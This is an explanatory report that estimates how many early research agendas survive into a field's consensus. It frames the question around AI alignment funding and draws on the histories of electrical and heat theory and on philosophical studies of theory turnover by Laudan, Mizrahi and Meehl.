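# How often early research agendas survive into a field's eventual consensus

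## What is a pre-paradigmatic field, and what counts as an agenda surviving?

A pre-paradigmatic field is one whose researchers do not yet agree on basic concepts, methods or standards for good work. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who wrote in 1962 about the early stages of sciences such as optics and the study of electricity. Many researchers now apply the term to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Not everyone in the field accepts it.

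Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from a group that works on the theory of agents, describes alignment as lacking a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though its researchers roughly agree on which problems they want a paradigm for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats even the field's name as having several meanings, and finds disagreements about values behind definitions that look purely technical. Standards of evidence are also unsettled. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes some, including adversarial checking of results, partly out of concern about premature consensus.

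People who fund AI alignment research, or are choosing what to work on, have a practical reason to ask how much of it will last. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, partly because "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created that fund, which holds more than £27 million and supports topics as different as cryptography and cognitive science. One project that UK AISI describes, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, draws on mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives. Each project belongs to an agenda, a line of research with a central claim or method that a group pursues over years. Older sciences also began with several competing agendas, and we can use their histories to estimate roughly how many will survive into the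 eventual consensus.

### Electricity before Franklin

A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is the set of concepts, methods, model solutions and standards that most researchers in a field share. *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes research without one. Every fact that might bear on the subject seems about equally relevant, so investigators collect whatever is easily available. Each writer has to rebuild the field from its foundations and is fairly free to choose experiments that suit his own starting point. In their books, these writers argue with rival schools as much as they investigate nature.

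Kuhn's fullest example is electrical research in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. He sorts the experimenters into three groups. The first took attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing as the basic facts, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. A second, much smaller group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Neither group could explain much about conduction, the passage of electricity along certain materials. The third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through materials, which made it hard for them to explain many of the attractions and repulsions that the others studied.

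The productive idea was that electricity is a fluid. If so, one might try to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two experimenters independently did so with the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores a charge and releases it as a shock. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar works. Joseph Priestley, the chemist who surveyed the subject in *The History and Present State of Electricity* (1767), considered this explanation the chief merit of Franklin's theory. As Priestley describes it, there is one very fine fluid, whose particles repel each other but are attracted to ordinary matter. A body with more than its natural share is positive, and a body with less is negative. In this theory, glass always holds a fixed and very large quantity of the fluid, so pushing extra fluid into one face of the glass drives an equal quantity out of the other. When a conductor joins the two faces,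 the surplus rushes through it to fill the deficit.

Franklin could not properly explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, since his theory held that both simply lack fluid. Kuhn argues that this did not matter much, because a theory has to look better than its competitors to become a paradigm, but it never explains all the facts. Sometime between 1740 and 1780, electricians began to take the foundations of their field for granted. Most adherents of the older views converted, and the profession ignored the rest. Franklin reported that the Abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

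### Which part of an agenda has to last

Whether most early agendas survive depends on whether one counts winning theories or useful contributions. Kuhn writes that the early disagreements usually disappear because one of the competing schools triumphs, which suggests about one winning theory per field. The same chapter supports a much higher figure if contributions count. Before Newton, several schools held incompatible theories of light, and Kuhn says that all of them at various times made significant contributions to the concepts, phenomena and techniques from which Newton built the first widely accepted account.

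The philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea of a research programme helps to separate the two. A research programme is a sequence of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) illustrates this with Newtonian mechanics, whose hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. These laws predict nothing about the night sky without a "protective belt" of further assumptions about the planets' positions, masses and speeds. If a planet strays from its expected path, researchers keep the hard core and change the belt, for instance by looking for an unseen body pulling on the planet. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory until Einstein's replaced it.

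An agenda can therefore replace nearly all of its belt and still be the same agenda. What settles its fate is the central claim or method. Comparing that claim with the later consensus, meaning what the field's standard textbooks and ordinary practice take for granted, gives four possible scores:

- Survived as core: the agenda's central claim or method is part of the later consensus.
- Survived in part: researchers dropped the central claim but kept a theorem, method, concept or body of results.
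- Did not survive: nothing specific to the agenda is part of the later consensus.
- Undecided: the field has no consensus yet, so there is nothing to compare the agenda with.

An agenda's failure to survive does not mean it was poor. Kuhn held that a new paradigm can lose explanations that an older one provided, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* calls "Kuhn-loss". He was describing revolutions that come after a field's first paradigm, but something similar happened with electricity. The French experimenter Charles Du Fay had proposed two electric fluids, each repelling itself and attracting the other, and this theory explained the repulsion that troubled Franklin.

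Du Fay's case also shows why the four scores need additions. Priestley reports that electricians universally discarded the idea of two fluids once they saw that a single act of rubbing produces both kinds of electricity. Robert Symmer brought the idea back in a new form in 1759. Anyone scoring Du Fay in 1750 would have concluded that his agenda had failed. Lakatos allowed for such reversals because he thought a failing programme can recover and judgements of its health are provisional. An agenda that researchers abandoned and later took up again therefore gets a separate mark, "revived".

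The other addition is descent, meaning a documented line of influence from the early agenda to the consensus. Later researchers sometimes arrive at an old idea without having heard of it, in which case neither the early work nor the money spent on it put the idea in the textbooks. Franklin has a good claim to descent because, according to Priestley, the next generation of theorists, including Franz Aepinus and Johan Wilcke, worked from his general principles. William Watson's claim to descent is weaker. He demonstrated the same doctrine of surplus and deficit to fellows of the Royal Society early in 1747, before anyone in England knew of Franklin's version, and Priestley thought his claim to the doctrine equal to Franklin's and perhaps prior. But the theory went by Franklin's name, and Franklin worked it out in detail.

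### Scoring the electrical theories

The denominator of a survival rate, the number of agendas that existed, is harder to get right than the number that survived. Historians write mainly about theories that won, or that lost in an interesting way. An agenda that a few people pursued for ten years and then dropped may be missing from modern accounts, and each omission makes survival look more common than it was. A list drawn up at the time gives a better denominator. For electricity, Priestley's chapter on theories provides one, and this report scores its seven main entries against the consensus of the late eighteenth century.

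| Agenda | Central claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early effluvia theories | Rubbed bodies give off a sticky vapour that carries light objects back with it | Survived in part |
| Du Fay | There are two electric fluids, each repelling itself and attracting the other | Survived in part; revived |
| Electric fire | The electric fluid is the chemical principle of fire | Did not survive |
| Boulanger | The electric fluid is the finer part of the atmosphere | Did not survive |
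| Wilson | Newton's ether causes electrical effects | Did not survive |
| Nollet, with Du Tour | Fluid streams out of and into an electrified body at the same time | Did not survive |
| Watson and Franklin | There is one fluid, and charge is a surplus or deficit of it | Survived as core |

Of the seven agendas, one survived as core, two survived in part, and four left nothing specific behind. Several of these classifications are debatable.

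Nollet and Étienne-François Du Tour are in the same row because their theories have the same hard core. Nollet supposed that bodies have separate pores for each of his two opposite streams, so that the streams would not collide. Du Tour added that the streams vibrate differently and that one is more copious than the other. Both proposals change the protective belt. Counting Du Tour separately would give eight agendas and one more failure.

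The effluvia theories get partial credit because Home (1967), in *Francis Hauksbee's theory of electricity*, found a strong continuity between one of them, by the English experimenter Francis Hauksbee, and the theory that eventually replaced it. Priestley also hints at this when he reports that Franklin's early followers still spoke of electric "atmospheres" around charged bodies, until Aepinus argued that the theory worked better without them. From Priestley alone, though, one would probably score the effluvia theories as dead, since he says that electricians gave up the returning vapour entirely.

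Du Fay and Franklin are hard to score. After 1759 electricians disagreed for many years about whether there was one fluid or two, and Kuhn notes that they soon concluded no experiment could tell the difference. On a strict reading, the field never settled on either theory. Franklin scores higher because Kuhn treats Symmer's two-fluid proposal as a version of Franklin's theory, and both camps relied on what that theory had achieved. Du Fay certainly contributed the finding that there are two opposite kinds of electricity, which everyone kept under the new names of positive and negative. The scores also depend on the date of the comparison. Franklin would arguably drop to "survived in part" against a modern physics textbook, which has conserved charge but no special electric fluid.

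Priestley compiled his list twenty years after Franklin's theory appeared, when most English electricians had already adopted it and the contest was no longer open. He says that new theories multiplied after the Leyden jar, and that many were "beings of a day" that their own authors soon rejected. He deliberately left these out and covered only some of the principal theories that still had adherents. Including the short-lived theories would lower the share that survived as core below one in seven, perhaps far below.

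By contrast, the chapter's omission of Stephen Gray lowers the survival rate. He has no entry because the chapter is about theories, and his main achievement was to establish the phenomenon of conduction. *Social mobility and scientific change* (2009) notes that historians have always given Gray's "electrical communication", the forerunner of conductivity, an important role in electrical research. Counting his work as an agenda gives two core survivors in eight. Kuhn's three groups, which are a modern historian's summary, would give one in three. All of these counts of the same episode are defensible.

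### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate, such as one in seven, is the share of cases in a defined group that have a given outcome. People use base rates as starting estimates. An insurer who knows only a driver's age starts with the accident rate for drivers that age and adjusts the estimate after learning more about the driver. Similarly, someone assessing a new research agenda might start with how often comparable agendas lasted before considering its own merits.

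The reference class is the group that supplies the rate, and a useful estimate depends on choosing it sensibly. The driver belongs to an age group, a town and the set of people who own a certain model of car, and each has its own accident rate. A research agenda also belongs to several groups. It may be a theory or an experimental method, and it may have had hundreds of followers or only its author. Seven theories from one science are far too few to represent all of these. Kuhn thought the electrical pattern was typical, and he named the study of heat before Joseph Black and the study of heredity among the fields that had gone through the same kind of disagreement.

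However, all the fields on his list eventually reached a consensus, which is how he could recognise their earlier periods as pre-paradigmatic. He left open whether parts of social science had reached one at all. If a field never settles, its agendas stay "undecided" and are never counted. A survival rate from electricity, heat or heredity therefore applies to a new field only if we assume that the new field will settle too.

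## Has anyone measured how often scientific theories last?

Several people have tried to count how many scientific theories last, usually while arguing about something else, and their answers differ widely. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan guessed that science had discarded about six successful theories for every one it kept. Some thirty years later another philosopher, Moti Mizrahi, drew a random sample of theories and found that scientists had abandoned only 15% of them. Much of the difference comes from how each chose his theories.

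### Laudan's list

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the argument behind Laudan's guess to a dispute in Paris in the 1890s over the "bankruptcy of science". Critics such as Leo Tolstoy pointed to the many theories that scientists had given up, and concluded that the current ones would be given up too. The mathematician Henri Poincaré replied in 1900 that parts of old theories survive. Augustin Fresnel had derived laws for reflected light from a theory of vibrations in an ether, and the same equations reappeared in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism with a different interpretation. On the four-point scale used for the electrical theories, Fresnel's ether theory would score "survived in part".

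Laudan was attacking scientific realism, the view that our most successful theories are at least approximately true. Realists often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were false. Laudan answered with a list of twelve once-successful theories and theoretical entities that scientists now reject. It includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, phlogiston, and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. Philosophers use such cases to support the "pessimistic induction", the argument that most of the successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so most of today's probably will too. Laudan may have meant only that success is poor evidence of truth.

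Laudan's ratio of six to one was an impression, not a count. Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* quotes him as writing "I daresay" that one could find "half a dozen" discarded theories for each successful one that we still accept. He was also asking whether the things a theory described exist, which is a harsher test than whether any part of the theory was kept. His list includes the effluvial theory of static electricity simply as a failure, although it survived in part on the four-point scale.

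Laudan's list can't show how often theories fail, because he chose only theories that had failed. Peter Vickers, another philosopher, later compiled twenty cases, but he too selected them to challenge realism. Laudan's examples are also old. Ludwig Fahrbach, who used publication counts to measure the growth of science, found that scientists had abandoned all of them more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5% of the scientific work to date. If later theories rest on much more evidence, the early failures may be weak evidence about whether those theories will last.

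Even a complete list of discarded theories could mislead. Saatsi (2005) explains the problem, known as the turnover fallacy, with a ten-member board that has seen many changes of personnel in ten years. Those changes don't show that most of the present members will soon leave, because nine may have served throughout while only the tenth seat changed hands. Similarly, suppose nine fields still hold their first accepted theory, while a tenth has discarded twenty and now holds its twenty-first. Two-thirds of all the theories ever accepted in these ten fields have been discarded, yet nine of the fields have never replaced a theory. The survival rate per theory therefore differs from the survival rate per field, and a single field with high turnover can dominate the first.

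### Drawing theories at random

Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, tried to replace the hand-picked list of theories with a random sample. *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a philosopher's blog post, describes his method. He searched Oxford's dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics, along with *The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science*, for the word "theory". He found 124 instances and used a random number generator to pick 40. He then sorted these by whether scientists accept them, have abandoned them or still debate them.

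Six of the 40 theories, or 15%, were abandoned. Counting the debated theories as false too raised the figure to 27%. Both figures are far below the roughly 86% implied by Laudan's ratio of six to one. With a sample of only 40, six abandoned theories are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 29%. Even the top of that range is far below Laudan's figure, so if the sample is unrepresentative, the cause must be where Mizrahi drew it from rather than chance.

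Ruhmkorff thinks the sample was biased toward accepted theories. Three of the four books are reference works for current science, so their editors have no particular reason to cover discarded theories as fully as accepted ones. The blog post makes the same objection and suggests looking at the historical companion alone. It adds that there has been less time to find evidence against recent theories, and that many of the sampled theories may not be fundamental enough to matter to the debate about realism.

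Mizrahi counted uses of a word partly to avoid having to decide where one theory ends and the next begins, a problem that also came up with Nollet and Du Tour. For example, the modern account of evolution could be one theory, or each of its claims about natural selection and genetic drift could be a separate theory. But with this method the sample depends on naming habits, and a large framework gets the same weight as a narrow formula.

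The philosopher K. Brad Wray called these results preliminary and asked for more work of the same kind. Mizrahi responded with a second sample in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He searched the chemistry and physics dictionaries and the historical companion for "theory", "entity" and "posit", got 1,046 entries, and again drew 40. He classed 32 as accepted, five as debated and three as abandoned.

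The second sample is less informative than the first, because most of its entries are not theories. The accepted group includes "atom", "molecule", "isotope" and "oxidation", which nearly all chemists take for granted, and it is hard to say what rivals they would have had. Some of the sorting is also doubtful. The three abandoned entries include epigenesis, the idea that an embryo's parts form gradually instead of being present in miniature from the start, which embryologists arguably came to accept. "Jumping genes" is listed as debated, although biologists now treat them as an ordinary part of genetics. Because only three entries are classed as abandoned, moving one into or out of that group changes the failure rate by a third.

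Mizrahi also searched articles held by the publisher Springer for "posit", "posited" and "positing", and examined 50 random results from the life sciences and 50 from physics. He found 32 theoretical entities in current use in the life sciences results and 42 in the physics results. He compared these totals with the twelve entries on Laudan's list and the twenty on Vickers's, and argued that a history full of abandoned theories would have produced the opposite pattern. The comparison is weak because Laudan could have stopped at five entries or gone on to fifty. The articles also date from 1982 onwards, and scientists writing in that period would naturally discuss what was believed at the time.

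Mizrahi's last test used JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals. Since the 1800s, the share of biology articles that mention oxygen has risen far above the share that mention phlogiston. In physics, "molecule" has similarly risen above "caloric", and "field" above "aether". These curves show that winning ideas get used, but Mizrahi picked the pairs knowing which ideas had won. He defends his reliance on recent literature by citing Fahrbach's estimate that scientists did half of all their work in the last 15 to 20 years. That makes recent articles representative of scientific publishing, but not of theories old enough to have had a fair chance of failing.

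Ruhmkorff suggests a better design, in which historians would report, field by field, which theories scientists accepted, when, how widely and for how long. The analysis would then treat a theory that is still accepted the way medical researchers treat a patient who is alive when a trial ends. Standard statistical methods can use the fact that the patient has survived so far without assuming anything about what happens later. A theory accepted in 2010 and still accepted today would count only as having lasted since 2010.

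In medicine, John Ioannidis examined 45 studies that had each been cited more than a thousand times. Later, more powerful studies contradicted 16% of them and found that another 16% had overstated the effect at least twofold. Nobody had properly retested 24%. Ruhmkorff calculates that 41% of the retested findings failed to hold up, counting the overstated ones. Ioannidis could do this because published studies are easy to count and citations give a rough measure of influence. But he examined single findings, such as whether vitamin E prevents heart disease, and a research agenda can survive the failure of many such findings.

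### Meehl and Faust's actuarial plan

The most ambitious proposal came from two psychologists, one of them Paul Meehl. In *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), Meehl argued that the study of science should work more like life insurance. An actuary can predict death rates well enough from a few coarse facts about age, weight and medical history, without understanding why each customer dies. Meehl thought that a few coarse facts about a young theory might also predict whether it would last. He had spent much of his career comparing the predictions of experienced clinicians with those of simple formulas. He counted about 175 studies that made this comparison, and the clinicians almost never did better.

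Meehl developed the plan with David Faust. *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions* (Faust and Meehl, 2002) explains why historians' case studies cannot supply the rates. The history of science contains tens of thousands of episodes, so a method that works 1% of the time will still have hundreds of successes that its supporters can cite. A poor method that many people use can even have more successes than a good one that few use. Estimating a rate requires a representative sample, which in practice usually means a random one.

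Their plan also needed ways to score a theory. Meehl offered four as a start. The first rewards predictions that are both risky and accurate. For a single experiment, he defined it as

C = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

where S is the range of results that seemed possible beforehand, I is the width of the range that the theory allows, and D is the distance by which the result falls outside that range. Suppose a measurement could have come out anywhere between 0 and 100. One theory predicts 40 to 50, and the result is 52. The theory misses by 2 and scores 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. A vaguer rival predicts 10 to 90. It is correct, but it scores only 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. A theory's overall score is the average across its experiments.

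The second measure covers theories that predict only the shape of a curve, and gives higher scores for shapes that are rare in the field's literature. The third is breadth, the share of the field's kinds of experiment for which the theory makes any prediction. The fourth is whether the theory connects with theories at another level, as genetics does with chemistry. Faust and Meehl mentioned other candidates, including parsimony, rigour and mathematical beauty. They did not claim to know which would work, and wanted to test them against the historical record.

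In Meehl's proposed test, researchers would choose a field such as biochemistry and randomly select "mini-theories", modest proposals about questions like the structure of benzene or how photosynthesis works. He wanted to avoid grand theories such as Newton's and Darwin's. For each question, the researchers would take two rival theories proposed at about the same time. They would count the experiments performed on each theory before scientists abandoned it or textbooks began to present it as fact, and calculate its four scores at the halfway point, which Meehl called its "experimental half-life". Fifty years in the textbooks would count as success. The researchers would then use a standard statistical technique to find the weighting of the four scores that best separated successful theories from failed ones. Meehl said he would give up his first measure if a dozen theories from different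 sciences showed almost no relation between it and long-term survival.

He next wanted to compare the formula's accuracy with the opinions of scientists at the time. Faust and Meehl outlined a similar study for research grants. They would use a statistical model to find which reviewers' ratings of old proposals, and which facts such as the applicant's record, had predicted good results. Nobody sees how rejected proposals would have turned out, so they suggested using proposals that one agency had turned down and another had funded unchanged.

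No published study appears to have sampled theories at random, scored them early on and checked the scores against what happened to the theories later. Meehl asked a sample of psychologists how much weight to give different aspects of a theory's closeness to the truth, and they disagreed. He also calculated that the choice of weights would make little difference to the totals. The historian Frank Sulloway built a large database on scientists' reactions to new theories, which Faust and Meehl took as proof that the necessary records could be collected. But Sulloway studied the scientists, including their ages and birth order, and did not score the theories. In 2002, ten years after Meehl's long paper, he and Faust still described both of their main studies as yet to be done.

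The design would also have had trouble measuring how many agendas last. Meehl was willing to drop theories that died before anyone had run many experiments on them, much as Priestley left out the short-lived ones. And if every question in the sample has two rivals and one winner, the survival rate is one half by construction. Such a study could show what winners have in common, but not how rare they are. Someone assessing a young theory would also be unable to tell when it had reached the middle of its life, because that can be known only after the theory's life is over.

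### Theories that nobody has thought of yet

All these counts include only theories that somebody has proposed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that the theories nobody has thought of are more worrying. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory available without thinking of another that the same evidence supported equally well and that later scientists adopted. Mizrahi's *Historical Inductions* lists the eight sequences of theories that Stanford gave as evidence. In one, physicians explained disease first by an imbalance of bodily humours, then by bad air, then by contagion and finally by germs. Stanford inferred that our present theories probably have unconceived alternatives too.

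Mizrahi objects, as he did to Laudan, that eight chosen sequences are not a sample. Ruhmkorff thinks the record shows at most that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives that exist. In his view, it does not show that alternatives still exist today, or that a whole scientific community would miss them.

He also points out that failures can be encouraging, because each one removes a wrong answer. To show how this pulls against pessimism, he imagines an urn that should hold 100 balls, one red and the rest white. The red ball is the true theory, but there is a 10% chance that it leaked out before anyone started drawing. After *i* white balls in a row, the probability that the red one is missing is

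0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (100 − *i*)/100)

The chance that the right ball was never there is 11% after ten failed draws, 18% after fifty, 53% after ninety and 92% after ninety-nine. Each failure raises this chance, but it also makes each remaining ball more likely to be the right one. Ruhmkorff doubts that the model fits real science, because scientists do not begin with a full set of candidates and the answer depends heavily on the assumed chance of a leak.

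Stanford's point matters more for a young field than for a mature one, even if his general conclusion is too strong. A list of electrical theories drawn up in 1740, before Franklin proposed his, would have included none whose core survived, compared with one in seven on Priestley's later list.

### What the counts leave out

Laudan's theories were all successful in their day, and most of Mizrahi's had earned a place in a reference book, so they had already survived the stage at which most proposals disappear. An agenda in an unsettled field must first gain researchers' acceptance and then keep it. The existing studies address only whether accepted theories stay accepted.

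A rough calculation shows how much this omits. If one agenda in seven becomes its field's accepted theory, as in Priestley's list, and scientists later abandon 15% of accepted theories, as in Mizrahi's first sample, about 12% of the original agendas would last. If scientists abandoned half of all accepted theories instead, about 7% would last. Laudan and Mizrahi were arguing over differences like this one, but both counted only accepted theories, which would leave out six of the seven agendas. Estimating how many agendas fail before acceptance means going back to sciences that were once unsettled and following all the known rivals forward, including those that never reached a textbook.

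## What became of the early theories of heat?

Kuhn's list of once-unsettled fields includes the study of heat before Joseph Black, the Scottish chemist who distinguished heat from temperature in the 1760s. But physicists still disagreed about what heat is for most of the following century. Some thought it was a fluid, some a motion of the particles of matter, and some a vibration of the ether, the medium they believed carried light. Others worked out how heat spreads, or how much work an engine can get from it, without settling what heat is. By about 1870 the leading physicists agreed that heat is a form of energy, that an engine can turn only part of it into work, and that the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules.

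### The caloric fluid

At the start of this period, the leading theory was that heat is a weightless fluid called caloric. Supporters believed that its particles repelled each other and were attracted to ordinary matter, and that they could not be created or destroyed. In the 1780s, the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who helped name the fluid, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace measured quantities of heat by weighing the ice that a hot body melted.

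*History of the Kinetic Theory of Gases* (Brush, 2004) describes how the fluid could explain a good deal. In this theory, a gas presses on its container because its caloric repels itself. Temperature is the density of free caloric, so compressing a gas heats it by packing the same amount into less space. Melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer because some of the caloric binds to the particles and stops affecting the temperature. But the theory did not fit the chemist Joseph Gay-Lussac's finding that a gas expanding into a vacuum hardly changes temperature, even though its caloric must be spreading out. Few people saw the importance of this until much later.

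Laplace also used caloric to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which came out about 15% too low. Newton had in effect assumed that the air in a sound wave stays at one temperature. Laplace argued that each compression frees some caloric and warms the air, which makes the air springier and the sound faster. The corrected speed is

v = √(γP/ρ)

where P is the pressure of the air, ρ is its density, and γ is the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air γ is about 1.4, which raises Newton's figure by 18%. Physicists still use this formula.

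Joseph Fourier asked a narrower question, namely how the temperature inside a solid body changes over time. For a thin bar, his answer was

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is the temperature at position x and time t, and α depends on the material. In words, a point warms up if it is cooler than the average of its immediate surroundings, and it warms faster the larger the gap. Fourier won a prize from the Paris academy for this work in 1812, though the judges had doubts about its rigour, and he published the full theory in 1822. According to Victorian Web, he began by avoiding speculation about caloric. The equation assumes that no heat appears or disappears inside the bar, but it does not matter what the heat is made of.

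Brush (1970), in *The Wave Theory of Heat*, puts the height of caloric's popularity at about 1825, when its supporters included many of the leading scientists, especially in Paris. Many of them were cautious, and often wrote that most of the facts would fit equally well if heat were a motion. Within ten years most scientific opinion had moved away from caloric, though despite this caution an observer in 1825 might well have expected it to last another generation.

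### Heat as motion, and then as waves

The main opponents of caloric were Count Rumford, who supervised the boring of cannon in Munich, and the English chemist Humphry Davy. In 1798 Rumford reported that horses turning a blunt borer against a brass cannon under water had boiled the water in two and a half hours. The friction seemed able to produce heat for as long as the horses kept walking. If heat were a fluid, the brass should eventually have run out of it, so Rumford concluded that heat is a kind of motion. Davy reached the same conclusion after melting ice by rubbing two pieces together.

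These experiments were famous but converted few people. Caloric's supporters had replies to them, and also argued that heat can't be a motion of matter because the Sun's heat reaches the Earth through empty space. This argument sounded convincing while most physicists still thought that light was a stream of particles. Between 1815 and 1830, however, they came to see light as a wave in the ether. Experiments by the Italian physicist Macedonio Melloni and others then showed that radiant heat reflects, refracts and polarizes as light does, so heat was probably a vibration too.

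Brush shows that what he calls the wave theory of heat was widely accepted in the 1830s and 1840s, though most later histories leave it out. André-Marie Ampère gave it its best-known form in 1832 and 1835. He imagined atoms vibrating in the ether and passing their motion to one another through it. If the flow between groups of atoms is proportional to the difference in their energy of vibration, Fourier's equation follows. Ampère admitted that substituting "quantity of caloric" for energy of vibration gave the same result. Nobody in those decades used the wave theory to derive a measurable prediction that the caloric theory did not also give, so its success rested mostly on the analogy with light.

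In the early 1840s, the idea that heat is a motion of matter itself was out of favor. T. S. Traill, in his article on heat for the 1842 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, called it "vague and unsatisfactory". C. Bailly mentioned it in an 1841 French textbook only to say that observations had refuted it and that physicists had generally abandoned it. Ten years later it was becoming the accepted theory.

### Carnot's argument about engines

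Sadi Carnot, a young French engineer, wanted to know whether steam engines could be improved indefinitely, and whether some other substance would work better than steam. In a short book of 1824, he assumed that heat is caloric and that all the caloric entering an engine at the boiler leaves at the condenser. He thought the engine does work because the caloric moves from a hot body to a cold one, and compared this with a waterfall, which turns a mill without consuming any water.

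In that picture, any caloric that passes straight from a hot body to a cold one is wasted, like water that misses the wheel. Carnot therefore described an ideal engine in which bodies of different temperatures never touch. It consists of a gas in a cylinder with a piston, and it repeats four steps:

1. The gas touches the hot body and expands, pushing the piston. It takes in caloric, which keeps its temperature constant.
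2. The engineer removes the hot body. The gas goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The gas touches the cold body while the piston compresses it. It gives up caloric, and its temperature again stays constant.
4. The engineer removes the cold body. Further compression warms the gas to the temperature of the hot body, and it is back where it started.

The gas is hotter while it expands than while it contracts, so it does more work on the piston during expansion than the piston does on it during contraction. The difference is the work the engine delivers. Every step can also run in reverse, in which case the engine uses the same amount of work to move the same amount of caloric from the cold body to the hot one.

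Carnot then imagined a better engine, one that gets more work out of the same caloric passing between the same two bodies. Part of its work could drive his ideal engine backwards, which would return all the caloric to the hot body. Both bodies would be back in their original state, with some work left over. Repeating this would produce unlimited work from nothing. Carnot thought this absurd, and concluded that no engine can get more work from the same caloric than a reversible one. The maximum work from a given amount of caloric is therefore the same for steam, air and every other substance, and depends only on the two temperatures.

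He did not know how it depends on them, and could not say whether caloric falling from 100 to 50 degrees gives more work than the same caloric falling from 50 to 0. The modern formula for the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between boiling water at 373 K and melting ice at 273 K it is 1 − 273/373, or about 27%. An engine working between 100 and 50 degrees could convert at most 13% of its heat, and one working between 50 and 0 could convert 15%.

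Carnot soon stopped believing in caloric. Lecture notes from Linköping University quote his private notes, where he wrote that "heat is simply motive power, or rather motion which has changed form". Brush shows that he reached this view by thinking about radiant heat. He reasoned that if light is a movement, the heat that travels with it must be one too, and that a movement cannot produce a substance. Carnot died in 1832, and his brother did not publish the notes until 1878, so they did not influence what followed. Other physicists knew only the version of his theory that assumed caloric, mostly through an 1834 paper by the engineer Émile Clapeyron.

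### Joule's measurements and Kelvin's doubts

In the 1840s several people argued that work can turn into heat at a fixed rate. Julius Robert Mayer, a German doctor, calculated the rate in 1842 from the extra heat needed to warm a gas when it expands against its surroundings. James Joule, a Manchester brewer, measured it directly. In his best-known experiment, falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a tank of water, and Joule recorded how much the water warmed. By 1850 he had found that 772 pounds falling one foot could warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit.

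Joule and Mayer were among twelve people who, by Kuhn's count, reached at least part of the idea of energy conservation. Ten of the twelve published between 1837 and 1847, probably independently. Brush adds that the wave theory had prepared several of them, including the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, to think of heat as motion. The idea had a mixed reception. The Paris academy would not publish Mayer's paper until after a translation of Joule's work appeared in 1848.

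William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, exchanged ideas with Joule from 1847 but took about four years to accept that heat and work can each be converted into the other. Joule had good evidence that work becomes heat. If heat also becomes work, an engine delivers less heat to the condenser than it takes from the boiler, contrary to Carnot's central assumption. Kelvin did not want to lose Carnot's theory, which had just led his brother James to predict, correctly, that pressure lowers the freezing point of water. He also worried about conduction. Heat passing along a metal bar from hot to cold does no work, although an engine running between the same two temperatures would do some, and neither theory explained what became of that work. In 1849 he decided to keep Carnot's principle for the time being, because dropping it seemed to mean rebuilding the whole theory of heat.

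Rudolf Clausius, a German physicist, read Kelvin's paper and solved the problem in 1850. According to an abstract of *W. J. M. Rankine and the Rise of Thermodynamics*, he only narrowly beat Kelvin to it. For example, a reversible engine between 373 K and 273 K takes 1,000 joules from the hot body, does 268 joules of work and passes 732 joules to the cold body. Suppose a rival engine can get 300 joules of work from the same 1,000 and pass on only 700. As in Carnot's proof, 268 of the 300 joules are used to run the first engine backwards, so that it takes 732 joules from the cold body and returns 1,000 to the hot one.

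Under Carnot's theory, the two bodies would now be exactly as they were, and the machine would have created 32 joules of work from nothing. Under Joule's theory, the cold body has lost 32 joules, which supplied the extra work. The machine therefore creates no energy, and Carnot's proof fails because it depended on the machine doing so.

Clausius justified the conclusion with a different axiom. If the rival engine does just 268 joules of work, it needs about 893 joules of heat, while the reversed engine still returns 1,000 to the hot body. About 107 joules have then moved from the cold body to the hot one without any outside work. Clausius assumed that, in general, heat does not do this by itself. In 1851, Kelvin instead ruled out the first arrangement by assuming that no machine can produce work just by cooling something below the temperature of the coldest object around it. The two axioms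 are equivalent and are now known as the second law of thermodynamics.

Clausius and Kelvin kept Carnot's cycle, his comparison with a reversible engine and his theorem, and dropped only the conservation of heat. For an ideal engine, the ratio of heat to absolute temperature is the same for the heat taken in and the heat released. One that takes in 1,000 units of heat at 373 K, for example, releases 732 units at 273 K, and both ratios are about 2.68. Clausius later built the concept of entropy on this ratio.

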